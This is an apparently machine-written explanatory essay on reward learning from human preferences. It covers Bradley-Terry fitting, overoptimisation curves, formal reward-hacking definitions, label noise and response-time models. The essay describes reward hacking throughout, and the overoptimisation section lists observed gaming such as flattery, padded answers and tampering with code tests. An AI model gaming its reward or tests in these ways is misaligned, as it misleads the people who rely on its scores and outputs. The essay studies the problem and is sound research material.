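# Whether noisy or imperfect human data make learned rewards harder to game

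## Learned rewards, gaming, and the kinds of imperfection in human data

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that turn human judgements or behaviour into a scoring function, then train an AI system to score well on it. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as code. For example, people can recognise a helpful answer or considerate driving, but no formula captures either. Researchers call the scoring function a learned reward, or reward model. It stands in for the true reward, meaning what the people concerned want, which nobody observes directly.

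A learned reward only estimates what people want, so a system can raise its score without giving them more of it. This is called reward hacking, or gaming. Some of the errors that make it possible come from the human data, because people misclick, tire, hesitate, hold biases and disagree. The common practice is to try to remove all these imperfections. Another view is that some of them carry information, and that a reward fitted to data that keeps them is harder to game. Whether this is right depends on the kind of imperfection and on how the reward is learned from human choices and used to train the system.

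### From choices to a reward

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise a policy against the reward model. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its outputs. For a language model, it is the probability the model assigns to each possible response to a prompt.

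Feedback usually takes the form of pairwise choices. An annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to a reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, because only the differences between rewards matter. Fitting means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how engineers do this in practice: they take a language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single number.

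A slightly more general version adds a rationality coefficient β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β (r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0 people choose at random, and at large β they nearly always choose the better option. People who choose this way are called Boltzmann-rational. They pick better options more often, and err mostly when the options are close in value. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that give each annotator a separate β as a measure of reliability. But β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so an analyst cannot tell a careful annotator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences by their choices alone, and has to fix either β or the reward by assumption.

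Demonstrations fit the same mould. A person who drives a route or writes a response has chosen one behaviour out of everything they could have done, so the model becomes

P(behaviour b) = e^(β R(b)) / Σ e^(β R(b′)), with the sum over all available behaviours b′

and with two behaviours it reduces to the pairwise formula. Makers of language models mostly use demonstrations in another way: they train the model to imitate human-written responses, which gives a starting policy and no reward at all. Either formula is a claim about how people err. Where people err differently, the analyst has a misspecified human model, and the fit attributes to the reward what really belongs to the mistake.

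### Training a policy on the reward

Once a reward model exists, the usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, and π_ref a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference, and τ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for this weight. It has nothing to do with rationality.) The best policy has a closed form:

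π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ)

So each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward. A simpler alternative, best-of-N, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and before training it gives A with probability 0.49, B with 0.50 and C with 0.01. Annotators preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, so the fitted reward model assigns r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, which we assume are the true rewards. C hardly ever appeared, so almost no labels constrain its score, and the reward model gives it 3 when its true reward is −1.

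| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Optimal at τ = 1 | 0.655 | 0.246 | 0.099 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Optimal at τ = 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.061 | 0.495 | 1.93 | −0.05 |

Mild optimisation helps. Stronger optimisation doubles the learned reward again but leaves people worse off than before training, because answer C, which used to appear once in a hundred times, now appears in half of all cases. The labels comparing A with B were fine. Anyone arguing that imperfect human data make rewards harder to game therefore has to explain how the data change C's score, not just how they improve the estimate of the gap between A and B.

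### What it means for a reward to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves one reward and worsens the other, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

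Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, a proxy reward that counts just the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change of plan raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A plan that cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and scores 0.5 on the proxy. Switching to cleaning only the attic, for certain, raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the value to the owner to 1.

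This fragility is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may randomise), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. The paper's abstract omits the second case. The proof is short for policies that may depend on the past. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable, and consider a mixture that plays a policy that is best on both with probability λ and one that is worst on both otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value on each reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum, so any third policy matches some mixture on the first reward and some mixture on the second. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is hacking. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the rewards rank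 all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state, and show that it still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. Over a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

The paper acknowledges that this standard may be too strict. A reward counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if no training run would ever reach them, and a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. No realistic human dataset yields a reward that ranks every policy correctly, so neither clean nor noisy data will make gaming impossible, and "harder to game" has to be a matter of degree.

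### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the historical starting point for measuring that degree. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against these smaller models, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, while tracking the gold reward.

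The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants that differ between the methods, the curves were

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and everything past the peak is overoptimisation. The team chose the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty behaved like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training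 settings.

The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no random error, yet gold reward still eventually fell. Clean labels are therefore not sufficient protection against gaming. The paper also argues that noise in the learned score is not the main cause. Suppose that the score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting hard on the score then selects partly for noise, so gold reward rises by only Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) for each extra unit of score, but it never falls. The paper's expected explanation for the fall is mostly that optimization reaches responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the learned reward keeps rising with length well past the point where length helps.

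None of this shows that noisy labels would have done better. The team tried drawing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but reported only that the results were noisier. A gold model also doesn't capture the gap between what labellers mark and what they want, which the team names as the paper's main limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 used in place of gold reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), gaming in current systems appears as padded answers, flattery, invented justifications and, where models write and run code, tampering with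 the tests.

### Five ways in which human data fall short

Writers on this subject say "noise" for several different things, and the case for keeping it differs from one to the next.

Random error comes from slips of the finger or lapses of attention. It does not depend on the options and averages out over many labels. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a 2026 paper on reward design, formalises the distinction between this uniform label noise, which flips every label with the same probability, and noise that varies with the pair being compared. Uniform noise carries no information about the size of a preference. If everyone prefers A to B but one click in ten is wrong, the data show a 90–10 split whether A is slightly or vastly better.

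When mistakes cluster where the options are close in value, the error rate depends on the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann formulas assume this kind of noise, so under them a 60–40 split indicates a smaller gap than a 95–5 split. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that ambiguous or complex prompts also draw more errors. This pattern is related but distinct, because a prompt can be hard to judge even when one response is far better.

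Two annotators may both choose A, one immediately and the other after hesitating for half a minute. A dataset that records only their choices loses this difference, while one that includes response times, ties or degrees of preference keeps some of it.

Systematic error recurs for the same kind of option, so collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object. The annotators saw flat images and could not judge depth, so they rewarded the hand for moving into their line of sight to the object. Casper and colleagues also report that people rate confident wording more highly even when it is incorrect. Annotators can share such mistakes, and adding more annotators does not help when they do.

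The last kind of imperfection is disagreement, which can arise without anyone making a mistake. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people asked what to do on a trip, one of whom wants shops and the other a zoo. A 60–40 split in favour of option A can come from a hundred people who all slightly prefer A, or from sixty firmly for A and forty firmly against it. A model with a single shared reward fits the same reward gap between the two options in both cases.

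### How noisy real preference data are

Measured rates vary enormously, largely because the yardsticks differ. All the figures below describe labels; none comes from optimising a policy.

One way to measure noise in human judgments is to check whether people agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same response pairs again after three days, and they chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but this pattern is what we would expect if judgments are noisier when the two responses are closer in quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same annotator gave on similar prompts in existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of feedback on many language models, the median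 annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

Agreement between people depends heavily on the task. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose independently among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two agreed on 52.54%, and all differed on 8.29%. Uniform guessing would have given 6.25%, 56.25% and 37.50%, respectively. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators for each conversation turn and found full agreement on about a quarter of the data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *TaP* (2025)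 reached nearly 80% agreement between humans, compared with 60% to 75% in the work it uses for comparison.

Software can also flag suspect labels. Pan and colleagues ran one such program, Cleanlab, on five public datasets and estimated noise rates of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. These are rates of flagged labels, not verified errors, and they depend on the method. Yeh and colleagues had earlier checked HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, against eight highly rated reward models. At most three of the eight agreed with the human label in about 26% of cases, compared with the 39% that Cleanlab flagged. Yeh and colleagues also had people re-examine a sample. Where all eight models and a majority of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases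 were plain mislabelling.

In simulated robot control, human labels can be checked against a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that the labels contradicted this reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another, and calls the disagreement noise. But random error alone should not push the rate above 50%, which is what guessing would give. If the excess is not a sampling accident, the annotators were consistently judging something else, either because they misread the motion or because the programmed reward did not match what they cared about.

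### What counts as clean data

"Clean" data can mean several things. Some teams filter their comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent, and Yeh and colleagues produced HH-Clean, an automatically cleaned version of HH-RLHF. Other teams take a majority vote when a dataset has several annotations per comparison. The resulting hard label records only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split get the same label, whereas a soft label records the share of annotators on each side. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares the two. For demonstrations, cleaning means asking annotators to write an ideal response instead of recording what they would ordinarily do. Experimenters who need to know the right answer use a gold model, as Gao's team did.

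Labels increasingly come from an AI, with or without human supervision. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had language models label preference data under human guidance and found that the guidance brought the labels closer to human-verified ones, but acknowledged that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more than the humans did, though annotators who agree can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward fitted to AI labels inherits the blind spots of the model that supplied them.

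Each cleaning procedure removes something different, so a result about one kind of clean data is weak evidence about the others. Dropping close calls removes the comparisons that reveal noise that depends on how close the options are, and taking a majority vote removes disagreement between annotators. Using an AI annotator replaces random error with the AI's own systematic error.

### The question, stated exactly

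The comparison uses two equally large sets of human data on the same task, one with a particular imperfection left in and one without it. The same kind of reward model is fitted to each set, and a policy is optimised equally hard against each model. The question is which policy earns more true reward, or scores higher on the best available stand-in for it.

Two policies trained at the same τ may not be optimised equally hard if one reward was learned from noisier data. Random errors pull the recorded splits towards 50–50, which shrinks the gaps in the learned reward. If a tenth of labels flip, a 90–10 split becomes 82–18, and the fitted gap drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Since the optimal policy depends on reward divided by τ, the policy trained on the noisier data then moves less from its reference at the same τ. It may look more resistant to gaming only because it has been optimised less. A fair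 comparison matches the policies on KL divergence or, better, traces the whole curve for both. Matching the size of the datasets also needs care, because filtering discards comparisons, and a soft label from five annotators takes five times as many judgements as a label from one.

Many studies don't test what happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward. They measure how accurately a method recovers a reward, or how well the reward model predicts comparisons held back from training. Those results matter, but the held-back comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, and optimisation moves the policy away from that source. In the three-answer example, a test set that contained C once in a hundred answers would barely register the error that ruined the policy. Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal error on held-back comparisons perform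 equally well under optimisation, and found only weak evidence that they do.

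## What random choices reveal about the strength of a preference

One argument for keeping noise in human data is that it can show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Someone who never makes a mistake always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only the order. If someone errs more often when the options are close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their choices also reveal how far apart the options are. Economists call information about order "ordinal" and information that also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps "cardinal".

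Take three options, A, B and C, and two possible sets of true rewards.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B and C | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0, 2.5, 3 |
| Order from error-free choices | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Value of an even gamble on A or C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Better choice: a sure B or the gamble | the gamble | a sure B |
| B beats A, at β = 1 | 62% | 92% |
| C beats B, at β = 1 | 92% | 62% |
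| C beats A, at β = 1 | 95% | 95% |

Error-free choices are identical in the two cases, even though the right decision about the gamble differs. Noisy choices differ between the cases, but taking a majority vote on each pair would erase that difference. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the cleaned labels has no finite best fit, because widening any gap between rewards always makes the recorded choices more probable. In practice, a penalty on large rewards keeps the gaps finite. If each pair appears equally often, an ordinary penalty of this kind places B exactly halfway between A and C. The learned reward then scores a sure B and the gamble equally, which is wrong in both cases.

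There is good evidence that people err more when options are close. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes this as one of the most robust facts in psychology. It appears both when people judge which light is brighter or which sound is louder and when they choose between colours they like. In economics, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) found the same pattern with bets that people could take or refuse. They estimated each person's utilities from the bets that the person took about half the time. In the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility was larger. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) shows formally that if the chance of an error falls as the difference in utility grows, the utilities that represent this behaviour are cardinal.

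### What comparisons can pin down

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons. The results are proofs, and nobody trained a policy. The options are trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, and the value of a trajectory is its return G, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. If people are Boltzmann-rational with a known β, then unlimited data give the exact probability P that they prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, and the formula can be inverted:

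G(1) − G(2) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore determine all returns up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that this is enough to find the best policy, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the ranking of policies. If people also compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, including very short ones, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur.

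Noiseless comparisons show only the order of the fragments, which never changes when all rewards are multiplied by a positive number. In some environments, any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero also preserves the order, so the comparisons can't distinguish the transformed reward from the original. Skalse and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann comparisons leave the reward less ambiguous than noiseless ones do, but stress that this relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

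The lost information can include which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always earns 0. The risky action earns either a prize or −10, with equal probability. If people compare outcomes by their summed reward and never err, they prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whatever the size of the prize. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so two reward functions that fit the data equally well have different best actions.

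The second proof doesn't involve chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 3, or take a longer route of two steps with a penalty of 1 each. The longer route is better, but if its steps had a penalty of 2 each, the short route would be better. People who compare single steps without error prefer a step of the longer route to the short route's single step in both cases, so their choices don't show which route is better.

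Noise does not solve every problem of this kind. Knox and colleagues also show that adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the probability of any choice between segments of equal length, but can change the best policy in tasks that may end early. For example, an agent that earns a small bonus at every step may avoid finishing. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

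### When an optimiser can exploit a missing distance

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly. Best-of-N, for instance, selects the same response under any reward that ranks them correctly.

The same is largely true of training with a KL penalty. As 1/τ increases, the policy's expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the learned and true rewards. This covariance cannot be negative if both rewards rank the responses in the same order. So if the policy can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, and the learned reward ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, stronger optimisation never lowers the expected true reward, even if the gaps between the learned scores are wrong. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy went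 wrong because the learned reward ranked the worst answer first.

The distances between rewards matter when a system has to trade one result against another. Suppose the true rewards are those in Case 2, but the learned rewards are those in Case 1. The system can't get C for certain and must choose between a sure B and the even gamble. Switching from B to the gamble raises its learned reward from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers its true reward from 2.5 to 1.5. This meets the formal definition of reward hacking, even though both rewards rank A, B and C in the same order. The claim that an optimiser would find and use such a gap is an inference from the identifiability proofs, which involve no training.

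Training a language model involves trade-offs too, because all its responses depend on the same parameters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of one model that fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another that makes two small improvements on other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. They prove that no training method that uses only the winning labels can always find the best model. Their proof considers two people who agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. The two people give identical labels, so any method produces the same model for both, and that model cannot be the best one for both. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss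 fell, but 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss, so training was making trade-offs.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how bad these trade-offs can get. It treats training as choosing which of a model's existing capabilities to apply to each question, when the model cannot tell all questions apart. Even with unlimited error-free comparisons, every training method has some true reward on which the best attainable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities. Training is especially likely to pass over strategies that are rarely the favourite but do well overall. Double-checking each step, for example, makes answers to easy questions tediously long but corrects some answers to hard ones. This result is also a proof about what training could produce, and the paper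 does not train a policy.

Whitfill and Slocum used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses in two ways, recording either just the winner or the size of the gap, and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels. The policy trained on gaps reached a mean gold reward 50% higher, and did better after 2,000 steps than the other did after more than 14,000. This is good evidence that knowing the size of the gaps helps an optimiser. However, the gold model supplied the gaps directly, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have recovered them from noisy choices. The two policies were also trained with different loss functions. Finally, the reported result is how high the gold reward climbed, so it's unclear whether knowing the gaps would delay or prevent an eventual fall.

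### How many choices it takes

An estimate of the reward gap between two options from noisy choices is only as accurate as the estimate of how often people choose each option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring the gap with a standard error of half a unit takes about 4 / (P(1 − P)) repeated choices, where P is the chance that the better option is chosen. A gap of 0.5 takes 17 choices, a gap of 2.5 takes 57, and a gap of 5 takes about 600. The largest gaps are the hardest to measure because people almost never choose the worse option.

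Preference datasets rarely come close to these numbers. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, the datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, and a single choice can't show how often one response would be preferred. They also object that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the formula would treat them as equally important.

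Both objections have a partial answer. A reward model pools information from similar pairs, so it can estimate a frequency without seeing any one pair twice. It can also add up smaller gaps between intermediate options to estimate a large gap. But the estimated gaps then depend on which pairs the model treats as similar. Intermediate options are also little help in comparing a spelling mistake on one prompt with a medical error on another if nobody ever compares responses across prompts.

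Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, propose an algorithm with mathematical guarantees in which people compare a new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times, and the average answer, rather than a single label, is converted into a reward. The algorithm needs more repetitions when the curve linking reward gaps to choice probabilities is flatter. When choices are noiseless, the curve is flat except for a jump at zero, and Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy may then be impossible to identify.

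### Knowing the form of the noise

Even unlimited repetition isn't enough to identify the best policy if the analyst doesn't know how error rates depend on distance. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can remain undetermined even with only two candidate curves. In the three-option example, suppose B beats A in 62% of choices, C beats B in 92% and C beats A in 95%. If the same rising curve applies to every pair, the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, so an even gamble between A and C is better than B. But whether a gamble with a 30% chance of C and a 70% chance of A is better than B depends on the curve. On the logistic curve, B lies a sixth of the way from A to C, so the gamble is better. A curve that rises steeply at a different point could produce the same percentages with B almost halfway, making B better.

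*Sign-SZPO* (2025) observes that most algorithms assume the curve is known, and proposes a method for cases in which it isn't. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the assumption can be checked in practice, and give an example of a plausible curve under which choices reveal only the ratio of utilities within a prompt. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 then give a 67–33 split, but so do utilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Because the choices don't reveal how much is at stake in each prompt, they can't guide trade-offs between prompts. Under this kind of noise, the worst-case loss still grows with the number of capabilities.

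How to interpret errors in choice also depends on where the noise enters. Economists often assume that noise distorts the utility of an option. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) instead models it as an error in the amount of money a person would accept in place of an option. The frequency of errors then reflects the difference between the options' values in money, which need not be proportional to the difference in their utilities.

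Without any assumption about the noise, we can't even tell from someone's choices which of two options they prefer on average. Suppose x seems better to them by 1 in 70% of moments, and y seems better by 6 in the other 30%. They choose x 70% of the time, although y is better by 1.1 on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call it a well-known but rarely stated fact that nothing can be learned about preferences from random choices alone, so they also use response times. They cite a dataset on risky choices that supported different theories depending on whether the analyst allowed the amount of noise to vary.

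### When carelessness depends on the answer

The most practical worry is that people pay less attention to some outputs than to others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from ones that are "hard because hidden". In the second kind, one response is much better but seeing why takes effort, so people's choices stay near 50–50 and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses similar rewards. Comparisons that depend on spotting subtle errors in long, fluent answers are likely to be of this kind.

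In Case 2, the true rewards are 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C. Suppose A and B are long answers and C is short, and annotators read carefully when one of the answers is short (β = 1) but skim when both are long (β = 0.1). B now beats A in only 56% of choices, while C still beats B in 62% and A in 95%. The majority is right about every pair. Yet with unlimited data and equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model fits rewards of 0, 0.71 and 1.70. This learned reward ranks an even gamble between A and C, at 0.85, above a sure B, at 0.71, although the gamble is truly worth 1.5 and B is worth 2.5. The error comes from assuming that β is the same for every pair.

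Uneven attention can reverse the order in which the fitted reward ranks two options. In one of Xing's examples, annotators are ten times as attentive when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. A is the best option and most people choose it over B, but the fitted reward puts B first. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot generally separate reward from attention, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a more flexible one doesn't solve the problem.

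Some failures can be detected by checking whether the log-odds of different choices are consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of B over A and of C over B should add up to the log-odds of C over A. In the skimming example they add up to 0.75 instead of 3. Xing ran a test of this kind on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and found inconsistencies too large to be sampling error. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could differences in taste between voters. The test also misses some errors completely. If annotators consistently favour a familiar format, the log-odds still add up, and the preference for the format becomes part of the reward. Xing did not optimise a policy against the fitted rewards.

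Pooling people with different tastes also weakens the argument, though noise unexpectedly reduces the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many repeated choices by people who share the same utilities would reveal those utilities. When tastes differ and each person makes a single comparison, some loss is unavoidable. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best option in some cases has an average utility at least (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) times what any method achieves. This factor rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to about 5 at β = 10, as choices become less noisy. When choices are noisy, the share of votes roughly tracks average utility, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. When people hardly ever err, the votes show only how many people prefer each option. This is a worst-case bound with unlimited data, and noisier choices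 need more data to reach it.

### Distances without noise

Removing errors from the labels loses information about how strong the preferences are only if the analyst has no data besides ordinary pairwise choices. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles over trajectories determine all returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Boltzmann choices with an unknown β also leave the scale undetermined, so they provide no more information about returns than error-free choices between gambles do.

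In the three-option example, one error-free answer to "a sure B, or an even chance of A or C?" distinguishes the two cases. Further questions with different odds locate B more precisely. Each can halve the remaining range, so five are enough to place B within about 3% of the distance from A to C. Real answers would be less reliable, since people responded inconsistently to the gambles in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment.

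People may also judge a decision by how good it was when made rather than how it turned out. Knox and colleagues call this a preference based on regret, and prove that such preferences identify the best policy with or without noise. In their two-action example, people who judge this way prefer the risky action whenever the prize exceeds 10, even when it loses.

A more direct approach is to ask people how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state what they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A policy trained on these amounts produced the preferred response about as often as one trained on winners alone (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each case by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The gain was therefore concentrated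 in cases where annotators would pay more, though it was much smaller than in the experiment with gold rewards. Even a few numerical ratings may help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that the worst-case loss stays below a fixed factor when the number of ratings is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

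## Hesitation and response time as evidence of preference strength

A single choice shows little about how strongly an annotator prefers one option, but the time they take to choose may show more. Software can log that time without extra work for the annotator. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are nearly tied. Psychologists describe this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, and many methods for learning rewards from response times build on it.

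### How the drift-diffusion model works

Suppose someone is choosing between options A and B. They first spend some time reading or looking at them, which psychologists call non-decision time. They then accumulate evidence, starting from zero. At time t the total is

E(t) = v·t + W(t)

where the drift v is the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), and W(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance t. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary a first, and B if it reaches −a first. A higher boundary means more caution. Decisions take longer, but noise is less likely to carry the total to the wrong boundary.

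Let Y be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B, and let T be the time they spend accumulating evidence. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2av)

mean of Y = tanh(av)

mean of T = (a/v) · tanh(av), or a² when v = 0

The formula for P is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a, so an analyst who ignores the times is back with the usual model. The mean time follows from the mean choice. Noise averages to zero, so the mean total at the moment of choosing is v times the mean time. But the total at that moment is always a or −a, so its mean is also a times the mean of Y. Setting the two equal gives

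(mean of Y) / (mean of T) = v/a

Choices that are both consistent and fast therefore indicate a large difference in reward. With a = 1, the model predicts:

| Drift v | How often A wins | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

At a drift of 3, people choose the worse option about once in 400 times, and at a drift of 6 about once in 160,000. Ten choices for each pair would almost certainly all favour A, so nobody could tell the two drifts apart from the choices alone. But the average response times for those choices would typically differ by about two and a half standard errors.

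Timing choices helps most where the choices themselves are least informative. If the diffusion model is exactly right and a = 1, timing reduces the earlier estimates of the number of choices needed from 17 to about 16 for a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.5, from 57 to about 24 for a gap of 2.5, and from 600 to about 41 for a gap of 5. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, also found in theory and in simulations that response times add a lot of information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The choices are almost all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

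Response times can also distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing, which choices alone cannot do. Suppose one annotator has a = 2 and v = 0.5, and another has a = 0.5 and v = 2. Both pick the better option 88% of the time, but the first, more cautious annotator takes 3.05 units of time on average, while the second takes 0.19. This comparison only works if the noise W is equally large for both people.

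However, the ratio alone doesn't correct for uneven attention. In the earlier skimming example, β was ten times lower when both answers were long, so the choices understated the gap tenfold. If skimming lowers the boundary a, the ratio v/a overstates the gap tenfold instead. Someone with enough timed choices could combine the two measurements to recover the right gap, but a method that uses only the ratio and treats a as constant would still get it wrong.

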